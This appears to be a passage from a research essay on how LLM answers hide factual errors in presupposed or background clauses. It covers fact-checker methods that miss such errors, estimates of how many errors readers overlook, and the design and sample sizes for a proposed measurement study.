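The studies may disagree partly because they looked at different types of text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven openly available models with human writers on conversation, academic papers, instructions, stories and news. The models' grammar differed from that of the human texts in every case, but the closest model varied with the type of text. So figures for news or speeches may not apply to chatbot answers. AI models probably put more claims in the background than human writers do, at least in some kinds of text, but none of these studies shows how many of those claims are false.

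### How fact-checkers can lose a presupposition

Checking answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use automatic fact-checkers. In a common method, a language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own, and the same model or another one checks each claim against evidence. The answer's score is the share of claims that pass.

This method can miss a false presupposition at the first step. Consider the sentence "After Marie Curie left her native Vienna, she studied physics in Paris and won two Nobel Prizes." A full list of its claims would be:

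- Curie came from Vienna. (false)
- Curie left Vienna before studying in Paris. (false)
- Curie studied physics in Paris. (true)
- Curie won two Nobel Prizes. (true)

The sentence scores 50% on this list. If the model lists only the last two claims, the sentence scores 100% and the error is not counted.

The instructions for making the list can increase this risk. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a fact-checker whose prompt tells the model to copy claims exactly and not to "fix, rephrase, or interpret" them. This is sensible because a model that rephrases a false claim may silently correct it. But to list "Curie came from Vienna" as a separate claim, the model has to rephrase the words "her native Vienna" in the sentence about Curie, and the prompt forbids that.

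The same fact-checker also limits claims to four per sentence and ten per answer, so a 20-sentence answer gets an average of at most one claim for every two sentences. A model that has to leave out most claims will probably keep the main points.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, a system that adds implied information in brackets. If a user asks about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer includes "John has called for peace", Claimify may turn this into "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets make some hidden assumptions visible and mark the added information as less reliable than what the sentence states. But a false premise from the user's question could also end up in brackets, and a fact-checker that gave bracketed text less weight would then be more likely to miss it.

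A false presupposition can also survive fact-checking, because a fact-checker's questions may presuppose what they should test. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. A model might turn this into the question "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which assumes that there were Oscars that year and that a Bollywood film won one, although the first Oscars were in 1929.

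Their solution is to rewrite each of the model's questions as a series. The first question is whether there was an Oscar in 1928, the next is whether a Bollywood film won it, and the last is which film it was. They tested this on scientific claims (BioNLI) and claims from Wikipedia (WiCE), using three prompts for each. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, which is the average of a fact-checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

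| Test set | Gain from splitting claims into questions | Further change from removing presuppositions |
|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, all claims | 0.5 to 4.4 points | 0.0 to 1.0 points |
| BioNLI, 300 claims | 1.0 to 5.7 points | 0.8 to 0.9 points |
| WiCE | 1.0 to 4.8 points | −1.8 to 0.5 points |

Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. Roy Dipta and Ferraro write that removing presuppositions helped in every setting, but with two of the three prompts it lowered accuracy on WiCE. They didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. The test sets weren't designed around false presuppositions, so the method might help more with claims that contain them.

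Another option would be to list the presuppositions. In their prompt for users' questions, Wang and colleagues told the model that every question has at least one presupposition, which may be implicit. A model with a similar prompt could go through an answer sentence by sentence. But models often reject true premises when checking them, perhaps partly because the checking prompt allows only "true" or "false" and not "can't tell". These false alarms would inflate a count of background errors.

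### What the position of errors could cost readers

A made-up example gives an idea of how much the position of errors could matter. Suppose AI answers contain 100 false claims and 40 of them are in the background. The 40 is an assumption, because nobody has measured it. The detection rates come from the students in Baker and Wagner's second experiment, who caught 69% of errors in subordinate clauses and 80% in main clauses. These readers would miss:

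- 40 × 0.31 = 12.4 errors in the background
- 60 × 0.20 = 12.0 errors in main points

That makes 24.4 missed errors in total. If the answers stated all 100 false claims in main clauses, readers would miss 20, which is 4.4 (about 18%) fewer.

The next table shows how the result changes with the assumed share.

| Errors in the background | Total missed | Share of missed errors that were in the background |
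|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 21.1 | 15% |
| 40 of 100 | 24.4 | 51% |
| 70 of 100 | 27.7 | 78% |

At these rates, the total number of missed errors stays between 20 and 31, whatever share of the errors is in the background. The share of missed errors that come from the background varies much more.

Miss rates from other experiments would give different results. In Brédart and Modolo's experiment with clefts, people missed 34.1% of errors out of focus and 9.2% of those in focus. At those rates, with the same 40 of 100 errors in the background, readers would miss 19.2 errors, and moving all the background errors into focus would cut this to 9.2. But Glenberg's students caught more contradictions in given information than in new information, so moving contradictions out of the background could make readers miss more of them.

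Baker and Wagner's rates come from students who had been warned about errors, and mostly cover facts the students knew. People who ask a chatbot a question often don't know the facts. Suppose there are 100 false claims, and a reader knows the truth about only half of those in each position and misses all the others. The reader then misses 62.2 errors if 40 of the 100 are in the background, and 60 if none are. For this reader, not knowing the facts matters far more than where the errors are.

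### How to measure it

A proper measurement would need a count of the errors and an experiment with readers. The count could work like this:

1. Take a random sample of real questions and collect answers from several current models.
2. Have two people independently list every claim in each answer, including presuppositions and including claims that are true.
3. Have them label the position of each claim, with separate labels for presupposed, subordinate, unfocused and not at issue.
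4. Have other people, who haven't seen these labels, check each claim against reliable sources and mark it true, false or impossible to tell.

If the true claims were included, researchers could calculate separate error rates for background claims and main points, which they can't do from Zhong and Litman's 62%. If different people checked the facts and labeled each claim's position, knowing that a claim is false wouldn't influence the labeling.

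Annotators could find presuppositions with the negation and question tests. To identify at-issue content, they could judge whether a plain "No" or a "Wait no" is the more natural objection to each claim, a variant of the "Hey, wait a minute" test that *No, they did not* (2022) describes. Syrett and Koev's students didn't always agree on what a plain "No" rejects, so each claim would need more than one annotator.

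Other studies suggest that people can agree on such labels. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Garassino and colleagues reached values between .82 and .97 when labeling the type of presupposition trigger. But they had first discussed which passages contained a relevant presupposition and discarded those they couldn't agree on. They didn't calculate agreement for this earlier step, which may well be the harder one. A new study should therefore report how many presuppositions one annotator found and the other missed.

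Annotators may agree less about whether a claim is true. Ren and colleagues' three annotators reached only .59, on a similar measure for more than two people, when they judged whether an answer contained any error. Language models are not yet an obvious replacement for human annotators. Ren and colleagues tested six openly available models, and even the one that found the most errors missed 28% of the answers with errors. Newer models would probably do better, but a study that used them would first have to show that they catch errors in the background as reliably as errors in the main point.

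The annotators would also need a rule for repeated errors. A model may assert that Curie was born in Vienna and later mention "her native Vienna". Kim and colleagues describe how models stay consistent with their own false statements by elaborating on them. The simplest rule is to count each error once, by its position in the sentence where it first appears, and record later mentions separately.

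Asking the model directly about each background error would also be useful. If it answers "Warsaw" when asked where Curie was born, a direct question could have prevented the error about her birthplace. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings of a question are enough to tell fairly reliably whether a model can answer it correctly.

About 300 false claims would be enough to estimate the share that are in the background to within roughly 6 percentage points. If one answer in five contained a single factual error, as in the chats from 2023, collecting them would require about 1,500 answers. Current models probably make fewer errors, so the sample would have to be larger.

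The experiment with readers could use false claims found in the count, writing each one both as a main point and as a background claim. Asides and presuppositions should be separate conditions, because Baker and Wagner tested only asides. Each reader would see only one version of a false claim, and the rest of the answer would be the same in every version.

The readers should have an ordinary task, such as writing a short summary of the answers, and no warning about errors. They could press a button to report a problem, although seeing the button could make them suspect there are errors. Recording reading times would also show whether they slow down at errors they don't report.

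Researchers should test readers' knowledge after they read the answer, since asking about Curie's birthplace beforehand would draw attention to it. But readers who knew the birthplace and were then persuaded by the false claim would seem never to have known it, which was a weakness of Baker and Wagner's experiment. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers could give other readers an answer that doesn't mention the birthplace and test how many of them know it.

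The number of readers depends on the size of the gap. For detection rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of .80 and .69, the study needs about 240 independent judgements in each condition. Judgements from the same reader aren't independent. Suppose each reader gives five judgements, all in one condition, and the correlation between judgements by the same reader is .1. This multiplies the number needed by 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 340 judgements from 68 readers per condition. Letting each reader see different errors in both positions would recover some of the lost precision. If only judgements from readers who know the truth count, and half of the readers do, the study needs to collect twice as many judgements.

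Unwarned readers may also catch far fewer errors. If they caught 25% of errors in main points and 20% in the background, the same formula would give a sample size of about 1,090 independent judgements per condition. A small pilot study with unwarned readers would help in choosing between these sample sizes.
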